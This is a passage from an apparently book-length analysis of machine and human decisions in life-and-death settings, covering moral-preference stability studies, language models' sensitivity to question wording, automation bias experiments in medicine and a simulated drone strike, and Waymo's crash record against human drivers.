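### The same dilemma on another day

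Researchers can run cleaner tests with invented patients because they control the details and can present the same patients again. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people online to choose which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the order of the patients and their details shuffled to make the pairs harder to recognise. In the main study, 52 people answered enough questions to be included in the analysis.

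Three of the repeated pairs were easy, with almost everyone agreeing about them, and three were hard. In one hard case, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had one elderly dependant and had waited five years. Patient B would gain 20 years, had no dependants and had waited three years. B could also work longer hours after the operation but was obese. A received 53% of the choices and B received 47%.

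Participants gave their own usual answer more than 99% of the time in the easy cases and between 86% and 88% of the time in the hard ones. Only five of the 52 participants answered all six repeated cases the same way every time.

In the hard case above, two answers from different people would disagree about half the time, while two answers from the same person would disagree about a fifth of the time. By this rough comparison, most of the disagreement came from people weighing the facts differently from one another, and a smaller part from individuals changing their own answers. A hospital could remove the larger part by always giving such cases to the same person, but that would impose one person's values on every patient.

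Carelessness does not seem to explain the wavering. In this case, people spent an average of 13.7 seconds on answers that departed from their usual choice and 9.1 seconds on the others. Boerstler and colleagues also estimated how much weight each participant gave to each fact, and used this to score the two patients. The closer the scores, the more often that participant's answer changed, so people wavered mostly when, by their own standards, the patients had nearly equal claims. That makes the inconsistency easier to excuse, but a patient may still lose the kidney and die because of the day his case was considered.

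The researchers also fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session, then compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs. Some of the disagreement arose because 60 answers are too few to fit a model exactly. To estimate how much, the researchers simulated a participant who always followed fixed rules, and models of that participant agreed on about 89% of pairs. The nine-point gap roughly indicates how far real people departed from a fixed rule.

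A larger follow-up, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), found similar results among 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated case 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the case involved more trade-offs.

As the title suggests, some of this inconsistency may not be noise. Suppose a participant decides, after seeing many cases, that a patient's past drinking should not count against him. She has changed her mind, and sticking to her earlier answers would be no improvement. Another participant may change his answer because he is tired. Keswani and colleagues found signs of more than one process. Some people came to rely on fewer facts as the sessions went on, while others varied without a clear pattern. The choices alone did not show whether a person who relied on fewer facts had reached a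 simpler moral view or lost interest.

Researchers have proposed training allocation programs on answers like these. A program that learns from a single session will apply that session's judgements to every later patient, even if the people who gave them would no longer agree. The program will be more consistent than they were, but it may be repeating judgements that reflected a temporary mood.

Both studies are limited because their participants were members of the public who spent a few seconds on imaginary patients. A transplant team has more knowledge and time, and its members can argue with one another. Its decisions might be more consistent, although extra time did not make answers more stable here.

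### Machines and the wording of a question

A perfectly repeatable rule can treat similar patients differently for reasons other than leaving out a fact such as frailty. Suppose a program assumes that a missing blood test was normal. If two patients are equally ill but one arrives at night, when the laboratory is closed, the program will rate the night patient as healthier every time. Thresholds cause a related problem. If a hospital stops treatment at a predicted risk of 90%, patients at 89.9% and 90.1% will get opposite decisions, although no doctor could tell them apart.

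Language models face many more irrelevant differences, because the same facts can be worded in countless ways. In *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, Takemoto (2024) gave several models dilemmas from a well-known survey about driverless cars, in which the brakes fail and the car must either carry on and kill one group or swerve and kill another. Takemoto reported that the models broadly shared people's preference for saving humans over pets and more lives over fewer.

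Oh and Demberg repeated the test in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (2025), changing only the form of the question. They relabelled "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)", swapped the labels, reversed the order of the descriptions or altered the punctuation. None of these changes affects who dies. The table shows how often four models changed their answer after the relabelling, and how often they gave the same answer to all 16 versions of a dilemma. The number after each name is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

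| Model | Answer changed after relabelling | Same answer to all 16 versions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 | 53% | 0% |
| Mistral, 7 | 38% | 0.01% |
| Llama 3, 8 | 36% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 | 20% | 12.6% |

The smallest Llama was no more consistent than a coin toss, which would change the answer half the time. The largest did better but still reversed one decision in five because of a label. The models chose correctly far more reliably when one option killed people and the other spared everyone, so they had not simply misunderstood the task.

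Oh and Demberg also tested pairs of groups that differed in only one respect. They asked three versions of each question and counted how often the answers were not all the same. Coin tosses would differ 75% of the time. The largest model's answers differed 70% of the time when the groups differed only in sex, 22% when one group was larger, and 16% when one group was human and the other was pets. As in the kidney studies, answers were least consistent when there was least reason to prefer either option.

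Letting a label decide between two equally good options can cause problems when the label is correlated with something else. In Takemoto's scenarios, Case 1 was the option that favoured men in about three-quarters of the comparisons between men and women. A model that nearly always chose Case 1 therefore seemed to favour men, but that apparent preference came from the design of the test. The same thing could happen in a hospital. If a transplant program always lists the patient who registered first at the top, and the model tends to choose whatever comes first, patients who registered earlier will have an advantage that nobody decided to give them.

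Another irrelevant feature is whether the question invites a yes or a no. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared language models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas, and then ran a second study with 490 people. All the models except OpenAI's GPT-4o tended to answer "no", but people showed no such tendency. A model with this bias might answer "no" when a doctor asks whether to withdraw life support and "no" again when she asks whether to continue it, so the decision would depend on how she phrased the question.

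The models also showed a stronger omission bias than people did, meaning they more often endorsed doing nothing when action would have produced a better result overall. This may not be a fault, because many people believe that killing is worse than letting die, and someone who holds that view consistently will often refuse to act. By contrast, no moral view can justify giving contradictory answers to two versions of one question. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) argue in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* that correcting such tendencies is not neutral either. In their example, a driverless car stays on course and hits three people instead of one. Staying on course is not neutral, but neither is an engineer's decision to make the car swerve, because it rests on a view about what the car ought to do.

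Humans respond to wording too. Dentella and colleagues describe the standard example: most people prefer a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% death rate, although the two are identical. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that people more readily accept sacrificing one person to save several when they read the dilemma in a foreign language. But machines are inconsistent in some ways that a human colleague would not expect, and a doctor who knows how people go wrong may not think to ask a model the same question backwards.

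Another version of the test changes only who the person is. Xu, Zhu and Yan ran 50,400 trials in which nine language models faced dilemmas about people who differed in characteristics protected by anti-discrimination law. Every model showed significant biases, but the groups favoured varied with the model and the type of dilemma. The researchers controlled how each person was described, so family wishes and unrecorded injuries cannot explain the results, as they might in the American hospital data. A hospital that switched models could change which patients it favoured without changing its policy.

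Most of this evidence concerns models that are now old. Oh and Demberg ran their wording tests on freely available models released in 2023 and 2024. Barabadi and colleagues published in 2026 but tested GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They found that both models switched between following rules and counting lives from one dilemma to the next. This need not be inconsistent, since the dilemmas differed in ways that might matter morally. Dentella and colleagues say that more recent models show fewer human-like biases, and the larger Llama was steadier than the smaller ones. Newer systems may well do better on the same tests. But good results with one set of wordings would not show how a model responds to notes typed by a tired doctor, so a hospital would have to test it on such notes.

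### When errors come together

If a machine that passes every test of consistency is wrong about one patient, it will probably be wrong about every similar patient. Human judges whose decisions vary have this weakness to a lesser degree.

Suppose a system makes N decisions. Let s² be the variance of the error in each decision, and let r be the correlation between the errors in any two of them. The correlation is 0 when an error in one case gives no clue to errors in others, and 1 when all the decisions go wrong together. The variance of the total number of errors is

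N s² (1 + (N − 1) r)

The variances of the N decisions add up to N s². Each decision also pairs with the N − 1 others, and each pairing adds r s². When there are many decisions, the pairs far outnumber them, so even a small correlation matters.

If 1,000 decisions each have a 1% chance of error, the expected number of errors is 10, however correlated the errors are. The variance for a single decision is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, and the standard deviation of the total depends on the correlation as follows.

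| Correlation between errors | Expected errors | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 99 |

If errors are independent, a hospital group that makes 1,000 such decisions a year can expect between 4 and 16 mistakes in nearly every year. If errors have a correlation of 0.1, ten years out of eleven might, for example, pass without an error, and the remaining year might have 110. The average is still 10 a year, but anyone who judged the system on its first five years would probably conclude that it makes no errors.

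The correlation of 0.1 is an illustration, and the true figure will differ between systems. It will not be zero for humans either, because doctors in one hospital learn from the same seniors and follow the same guidelines. The Canadian centres and the British trend both suggest that whole groups of doctors can tend towards the same decision. Still, a program that every hospital uses would spread one set of mistakes further than any senior doctor could.

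Neither pattern is clearly worse. The expected number of deaths is the same, but an auditor is more likely to notice 110 patients who died for the same reason than 110 who died for different ones. A single change to the program can also correct the fault everywhere, while correcting as many separate human errors would mean persuading many doctors to change different habits. But someone has to be checking, and the records must show something the victims have in common. If the program's mistake was to treat missing blood tests as normal, the records would lack the results that could expose it.

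The usefulness of a second opinion also depends on how correlated the two judges' errors are. Suppose a program misses 10% of the patients who could recover, and so does a second judge. If their errors are independent, both will miss only 1% of these patients. If the correlation is 0.5, both will miss 5.5%, and if it is 1, the second judge adds nothing. Running the same program again is a poor check because it will mostly repeat its mistakes. A doctor is a better check if she makes mistakes on different patients, but seeing the program's answer before forming her own may lead her to make the same errors.

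## Experiments with humans who review machine decisions

Many plans for using machines in life-and-death decisions have a person review the machine's decisions to catch errors. But the reviewer can also overturn correct decisions, so she may add more errors than she removes.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a machine makes yes-or-no decisions and gets a share e of them wrong. A reviewer catches a share c of those errors and wrongly overturns a share w of the correct decisions. The errors she misses make up e(1 − c) of all decisions, and the errors she introduces make up (1 − e)w, so

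final error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

If the machine errs 5% of the time, 1,000 decisions contain 50 errors. A reviewer who catches 60% of them corrects 30 and leaves 20. If she also overturns 5% of the 950 correct decisions, she adds about 48 new errors, and the error rate rises from 5% to 6.75%. She lowers the error rate only if she overturns fewer than 30 of the 950 correct decisions, or about 3.2%.

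The better the machine, the fewer correct decisions she can afford to overturn. The table assumes that she always catches 60% of the errors.

| Machine's error rate | Errors in 1,000 decisions | Errors she corrects | Share of correct decisions she can overturn before review does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 120 | 15% |
| 5% | 50 | 30 | 3.2% |
| 1% | 10 | 6 | 0.6% |

A reviewer who overturns 3% of a machine's correct decisions can still slightly lower its 5% error rate if she catches enough of its errors. But if the hospital buys a machine with a 1% error rate, and she catches the same share of errors and overturns the same share of correct decisions, the final error rate is 3.4%, more than three times the machine's own. She could overrule the machine less often, but then she would usually catch fewer errors too. She needs better information to catch more errors without overturning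 more correct decisions.

The formula counts all errors equally, but one kind can be much worse than the other. Suppose a machine recommends 1,000 strikes, 50 of them on civilians, and an officer can veto any of them. With the rates in the first example, she stops 30 of the strikes on civilians and about 48 of the legitimate ones. Total errors rise from 50 to about 68, but strikes on civilians fall from 50 to 20. If a wrongful killing is nine times as bad as a missed attacker, her vetoes do more good than harm as long as she blocks less than about 28% of the legitimate strikes. An army could therefore have good reason to keep a reviewer who makes its decisions less accurate overall. This argument applies only if she can do nothing but veto, because an officer who could also order strikes that the machine had rejected might kill more civilians.

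### Average results

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured how well people and machines performed alone and together. In more than 95% of the combinations, the person made the final decision after seeing the machine's output. The experiments gave 370 results, which the researchers put on a common scale by dividing each difference in performance by its standard deviation.

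People working with a machine did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Where people were better than the machine, the combination beat both by 0.46 on average. Where the machine was better, the combination did worse than the machine alone by 0.54.

In one of the pooled studies, for example, the machine was 73% accurate at each of two tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the machine. People classifying pictures of birds were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the machine. By the formula, the people judging birds must have corrected at least 63% of the machine's errors, while those judging hotel reviews must have overturned at least 5% of its correct answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are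 also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

If that is right, human review helps most when the machine is less accurate than the reviewer. An intensive care doctor who predicts deaths better than a scoring system may gain from seeing the score, but an emergency doctor who overrules a more accurate model of heart attack risk may make decisions worse. However, the results varied widely between experiments, and many participants were students or online workers doing unfamiliar tasks. The studies date from January 2020 to June 2023, before most of the language models that doctors now consult.

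In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026), Berger, Burton and colleagues argue that these experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the machine. In a typical experiment, participants judged about 30 cases in a single session and never found out which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers behind the pooled results included conditions with such feedback.

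When Berger and colleagues reanalysed the data, human-machine combinations with feedback did slightly better than the better of human or machine alone (0.12), and those without it did slightly worse (−0.17), but neither figure was clearly different from zero. The difference between the two groups was also uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.69. The gap was wider when the machine explained its answers, with 0.30 for combinations with feedback and −0.31 for those without. Explanations may help only people who can learn which ones to believe. But none of the experiments randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the combinations with feedback may have done better for another reason.

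### Following bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when one's own information contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. One common explanation is limited attention. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who argued that people with several things to watch check the automated one less.

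Dratsch and colleagues measured commission errors among 27 radiologists who read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build confidence in the product, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that inexperienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better, but still fell from 82% to 46%.

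A pathology experiment seems to show a much smaller effect. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), specialists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, saw a program's estimate and could then revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, they crossed a 25% threshold to the same side as the program's estimate. Of these changes, 29 corrected an error and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The researchers put automation bias at about 7%, with or without time pressure, although time pressure seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

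The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the program was right or agreed with the specialist. It therefore does not measure how often a specialist who was right gave way to a program that was wrong, which a hospital would need to know. Overall, the advice did slight harm, causing nine more errors than it corrected.

### A simulated drone strike

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested deference to AI recommendations in a simulated drone mission. The 135 participants in the first experiment, mostly students, worked with a humanlike robot that was in the room or projected on a screen. The researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. They also explained that sparing enemies would lead to more civilian deaths, so never firing would not be a safe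 choice.

Each participant then went through 12 rounds:

1. Eight aerial photographs flashed up for 0.65 seconds each. Four carried a mark for enemies and four a mark for civilians.
2. One of the photographs reappeared without its mark. The participant said whether it had shown enemies or civilians and how confident they were.
3. The robot gave its own answer, which agreed with the participant's in half of the rounds and had nothing to do with the truth.
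4. The participant answered again and rated their confidence again.
5. The robot repeated its agreement or disagreement, and the participant decided whether to fire a missile.

When the robot disagreed, participants changed their identification 58.3% of the time, and in 61.9% of cases their decision about killing went against their own first identification. When it agreed, they almost never changed their answer. Their first identifications were right 72.1% of the time, but accuracy fell to 53.8% when the robot disagreed, little better than guessing. The robot's physical presence made no clear difference.

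In a second experiment, 423 American adults online reversed 66.7% of their decisions about killing when a machine disagreed with them, and their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. A plain machine that gave its answers in a text box was nearly as persuasive as the humanlike robot.

Participants did not follow the robot blindly. Those who changed their identification had been less confident in it than those who kept it (49 versus 66 on a 100-point scale in the first experiment). Participants were also less willing to change from "civilian" to "enemy" than from "enemy" to "civilian", so bad advice to kill was less persuasive than bad advice to hold fire.

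Participants had little chance of noticing that the robot was faulty, though Holbrook and colleagues say one might have expected them to, since it disagreed with them half the time. Two judges who are each right 72% of the time, with independent errors, will agree on about 60% of yes-or-no questions, or about seven in twelve. This robot agreed with participants on six in twelve. Participants also received no feedback. In the second experiment, they rated the robot's ability at the task 3.8 out of 5 and their own 2.9. It is reasonable to defer to a better judge, but they were mistaken to assume, without evidence, that the robot was better.

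The researchers do not claim to have reproduced a military decision. Participants had to remember which mark had been on a photograph, whereas a drone operator has to interpret what is on the screen. None had trained as operators, nobody was in danger, and they could take as long as they liked, unlike the officers who reportedly approved targets in Gaza after a brief look. Trained operators might defer to their equipment less because they know its faults, or more because it is usually right.

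### Machines and other advisers

Neither drone experiment included a human adviser who gave the same random answers, so they cannot show whether people deferred to the robot because it was a machine. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) compared human and robot advisers in a study of 62 US military cadets. For three months, 21 cadets worked on simulated operations with a human adviser and 41 with a robot that did the same job. Each cadet then faced an imaginary war with five options, ranging from saving all the civilians and losing all the soldiers, with about 6 million deaths, to saving all the soldiers and losing all the civilians, with about 4 million.

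The cadets chose, received written advice to minimise total deaths, and chose again. Ten of the 21 with a human adviser (48%) changed their answer, as did 20 of the 41 with a robot adviser (49%). The adviser then recommended minimising civilian deaths, and 28 of the 30 who had changed their answer changed it again, 16 of them back to their original choice.

People often say in surveys that they dislike machines making such decisions, and some of these cadets agreed. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." The robot's advice still changed about as many answers as the human's did, but the groups were so small that the true rates could differ by about 25 percentage points in either direction.

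The experiment also had no group that answered again without advice. In the kidney experiments described earlier, people changed 12% to 14% of their answers to hard cases with no prompting, so advice may not explain every change here. We can't call the changes errors, because the choice between fewer deaths and fewer civilian deaths has no agreed right answer. All the cadets received the two recommendations in the same order, and the second may have encouraged some of them to return to what they already believed.

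In a 2021 medical experiment by Gaube and colleagues, doctors received advice written by people, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that wrong advice in the experiment made doctors less accurate whichever label it carried.

These experiments provide little evidence that people defer to machines more than to human advisers. People who are unsure give weight to a second opinion, whether it comes from a person or a machine. However, a program's mistakes can affect more decisions than a colleague's.

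### Doctors and language models

Advice from language models also comes with reasons, which can make a wrong answer more convincing. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, the 44 doctors had all completed a 20-hour course on using AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers had planted serious errors in one group's advice, while the other group's had none.

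About 70% of the doctors consulted the advice, and those whose advice contained errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The course had evidently not taught them to catch every error. But the comparison group had good advice, so some of the gap may reflect how much good advice helped. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that included a no-advice baseline. The review reports that correct advice greatly improved their decisions, while wrong advice made their decisions less accurate than the baseline.

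Doctors also reject good advice. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 American doctors worked through written case descriptions, and half of the doctors had access to GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, which was not a statistically significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had it must have failed to benefit from much of its advantage. Two later trials found that a language model improved doctors' performance, but *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that neither showed that a doctor with the model automatically did better than the model alone.

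A 2026 experiment makes it possible to count both kinds of failure. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 doctors working in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. The doctors recorded an answer, saw a language model's answer with the sources it cited, and then gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts lead to this table:

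| | Doctor's final answer right | Doctor's final answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 577 | 67 | 644 |
| Model wrong | 31 | 61 | 92 |
| Total | 608 | 128 | 736 |

In the formula's terms, the model's error rate was 12.5%. The doctors ended up right on 34% of the cases the model got wrong, and wrong on 10% of the cases it got right, so their final error rate was 17.4%. The model helped the doctors a great deal, but it would have made fewer errors alone than they made with its help.

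When the doctors were right and the model was wrong, they gave up their answer in 17 of 48 cases (35%). When they were wrong and the model was right, they failed to adopt its answer in 61 of 171 cases (36%). The rates were about equal, but the second failure caused more errors because the model was usually right. A campaign to make these doctors more sceptical of the model might have raised their error rate.

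The doctors answered exam-style questions about skin conditions and could not examine a patient or get any information the model lacked. They might catch more of its errors when seeing patients in person. The experiment still shows that warning people about automation bias addresses only part of the problem.

One explanation for why people reject good advice is "algorithm aversion", in which people who have seen a program make mistakes prefer human judgement even when the program is more accurate. Steyvers and Kumar (2023), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, point out that the experiments behind this idea let people choose between human and machine only once, without learning how the choice turned out. In later experiments with repeated choices, people relied on the machine more selectively, depending on their own confidence, the machine's apparent confidence and its past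 performance. The dermatology results can also be explained without a special dislike of machines, since doctors who are sure of a wrong answer will often reject a correct one from anyone.

### Designs that help

A common proposal is to make reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. *Trusting the Tool* cites research finding that this reduces over-reliance. But the participants in the drone experiments and the doctors in the dermatology study all recorded an answer first, and many still gave up a correct one. The practice might also make people more attached to a wrong answer.

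Another advantage is that it preserves the reviewer's independent judgement. A hospital that keeps these records can compare them with outcomes, where it learns them, to see whether its reviewers correct more errors than they introduce. It can also combine the reviewer's judgement with the machine's by a fixed rule instead of leaving the reviewer to do it in her head. Steyvers and Kumar explain that such a combination can be more accurate than either one alone if their accuracy is not too far apart and their errors are not too closely correlated.

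When a machine and a doctor disagree on a yes-or-no decision, one option is to let a second doctor decide. Suppose the machine errs 5% of the time and the first doctor 10%, independently. They will both be wrong in 0.5% of cases and will disagree in 14%. If the second doctor settles 80% of those disagreements correctly, the final error rate is 0.5% + 2.8% = 3.3%, compared with 5% for the machine alone. The machine is right in 68% of the disagreements, so the second doctor must be right more often than that to improve on it. These may be the hardest cases, so a hospital would need to check that she meets that standard. It would also have to find time for another opinion on one patient in seven.

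Explanations of a machine's answers help less reliably. Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, explanations made no difference to how well people and machines performed together. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the machine's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone.

The dermatology study shows how a citation can mislead. When doctors were right and the model was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the model's sources supported its answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought one did. Doctors who already found the model convincing may have judged its sources more generously, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference. Still, a reviewer who sees a plausible source may believe she has checked the answer after confirming only that the source exists.

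The reanalysis by Berger and colleagues suggests that feedback may teach reviewers which advice to trust, but doctors cannot get that feedback for patients whose life support they withdraw. Hospitals could train reviewers on past cases with full treatment and known outcomes, although those patients may differ from the ones whose life support doctors withdraw.

A hospital or army could also divide the work in advance, so that the person does not review everything. Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, recommend giving people and machines separate roles and setting explicit thresholds for when a person should defer or overrule. A doctor might overrule a risk score only when she can name a relevant fact that it leaves out, like the broken leg in Meehl's example. She would make fewer needless reversals, but she would also have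 to ignore hunches she could not explain, including some that were right. Only three of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled assigned people and machines separate parts of a task in advance. These combinations beat the better of the person or machine alone by 0.22 on average, but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so they may have had no benefit.

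## The record of systems in use

Unlike experiments with volunteers and written cases, records of systems in use can show how a reviewer or a machine performs in daily work, where errors affect real people. In a driverless taxi, software makes the driving decisions. In American organ allocation, a formula ranks the patients, and people decide whether to follow the ranking. On a child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania, the workers who take the calls receive an advisory score.

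### Waymo and human drivers

Waymo runs taxis without drivers in several American cities. Staff can send a car information about a confusing scene, but the software drives. The company publishes a comparison with human drivers on the same kinds of streets in the same areas. Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by June 2026. The counts below are calculated from its published rates. The intervals are calculated from those counts, with the human rate treated as exactly known.

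| Outcome of crash | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

The gain is largest at intersections, where Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes and human drivers would have been in about 404. Waymo's cars were in 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with an expected 93 for human drivers. The gain is smaller for rear-end crashes (88 against 169), probably because a car can do little about the driver behind it.

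Waymo's researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed papers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two of them, which covered 7.1 million and 56.7 million miles. The first found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than human drivers have. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, studied insurance claims instead. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving recent models, so newer cars explain little of the difference.

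All of this work involved Waymo. The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint, compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion human miles in the same urban areas. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%), and its injury crash rate was 81% lower (68% to 89%). The mileage figures still came from Waymo, because no other driverless company publishes enough of them.

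The smaller sample gives much weaker evidence about particular kinds of crash. Waymo's rate of collisions with cyclists was 1.19 times the human rate, but this estimate was based on three crashes, and its interval ran from 0.38 to 3.69. Waymo's own larger count, which covers only crashes with injuries, shows 86% fewer collisions with cyclists than for human drivers.

### Building the human benchmark

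American companies have had to report even trivial contacts involving driverless cars to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. Human drivers often report nothing, even when someone is hurt, so comparing the two sets of records directly would make driverless cars look far more dangerous than they are.

Waymo assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported, so it divides the police count by 0.68. Without that correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 injury crashes per million miles to about 2.6, and Waymo's reduction compared with human drivers would fall from 82% to about 74%.

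Teoh and colleagues lowered the driverless figure instead. They read the companies' accounts of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22%. The test is subjective, and companies had blacked out parts of most accounts. But the two methods have different weaknesses, and their estimates of the overall reduction in injury crashes are close.

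Waymo and the IIHS agree less about individual cities. For San Francisco, Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS estimate 1.27. Waymo's figure includes a correction for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars do most of their driving. The IIHS figure is an average for the whole urban area. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes for the city, while the IIHS rates imply a 76% reduction in injury crashes and a 35% reduction in crashes of all kinds.

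Adjusting for location is sensible because a taxi in a crowded centre faces more hazards than a commuter in a suburb, so an unadjusted benchmark probably understates Waymo's advantage. Differences in speed may make that advantage look larger than it is. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with a limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes, and slower crashes do less harm.

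Waymo's injury figures are also lower because some of its cars are empty when they crash. Nobody was inside the Waymo car in 31 of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted. Empty cars can't explain most of the reduction, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes that set them off fell by as much as injury crashes did.

Finally, both benchmarks are averages over all drivers, including people who are drunk, distracted or speeding. They are the right comparison for estimating what happens when driverless taxis replace present traffic, but they don't show whether the software drives better than a careful, sober person.

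### Why deaths are harder to compare

Deaths are so rare that even hundreds of millions of miles reveal little about them. Suppose a fleet's true rate is r deaths per mile and the deaths occur independently. The chance of no deaths in n miles is e^(−rn). To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set this chance at 5%:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn ≈ 3 and r ≈ 3/n

After a fleet of self-driving cars has driven n miles without a death, the upper 95% confidence limit on its death rate is about 3/n per mile. If human drivers have 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, the fleet must drive about 250 million miles without a death before we can be 95% confident that its death rate is no higher.

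That human rate is now out of date. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) gives 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025, down from 1.19 the year before, which raises the required distance to 273 million miles. Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* gives a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which raises it to 294 million. Waymo's 271 million miles would fall just short of both distances even if nobody had died.

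At least two people had died in crashes involving Waymo's cars by June 2026. In January 2025, a speeding SUV caused a six-car pile-up in San Francisco that killed one person. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* reports that the Waymo was empty and had stopped at a red light. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault* describes a crash that September in Tempe, Arizona, in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and died after another car hit the motorcycle. A third person died in Dallas in August 2026, when a car hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

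With two deaths in n miles, the 95 percent upper limit on the death rate is about 6.3/n, compared with 3/n when there are no deaths. For Waymo, that limit is 2.3 deaths per 100 million miles. Its observed rate is about 0.7, which is below the human average, but the record is also consistent with a true rate about twice the human average.

The national rate is also the wrong benchmark for this count. When two cars collide and one person dies, the national figure records one death over the miles of both cars. But if one of the cars is a Waymo, the whole death is counted over Waymo's miles alone. A fair comparison uses the rate at which vehicles are involved in fatal crashes. Teoh and colleagues found 4,895 such involvements among human drivers, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would be expected to have about six over Waymo's 271 million miles, and the chance of two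 or fewer would be about 6%. This is encouraging evidence that Waymo is safer, but it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the human figure comes from earlier years and a different mix of streets.

The San Francisco and Tempe deaths belong in the comparison even though the Waymo does not seem to have been at fault. Many of the human drivers among the 4,895 were blameless too, so dropping only Waymo's deaths would bias the comparison in Waymo's favor. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to test deaths separately.

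A stricter benchmark that excludes drunk driving would require still more miles. Potter reports that about 30% of American road deaths involve a driver over the alcohol limit. Without those deaths, the 2025 rate would be about 0.77 per 100 million miles, and a fleet would need about 390 million miles without a death to match it. The exact figure would be somewhat lower, because the miles driven by drunk drivers should also be excluded, but nobody knows how many there are.

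### Mistakes that crash rates miss

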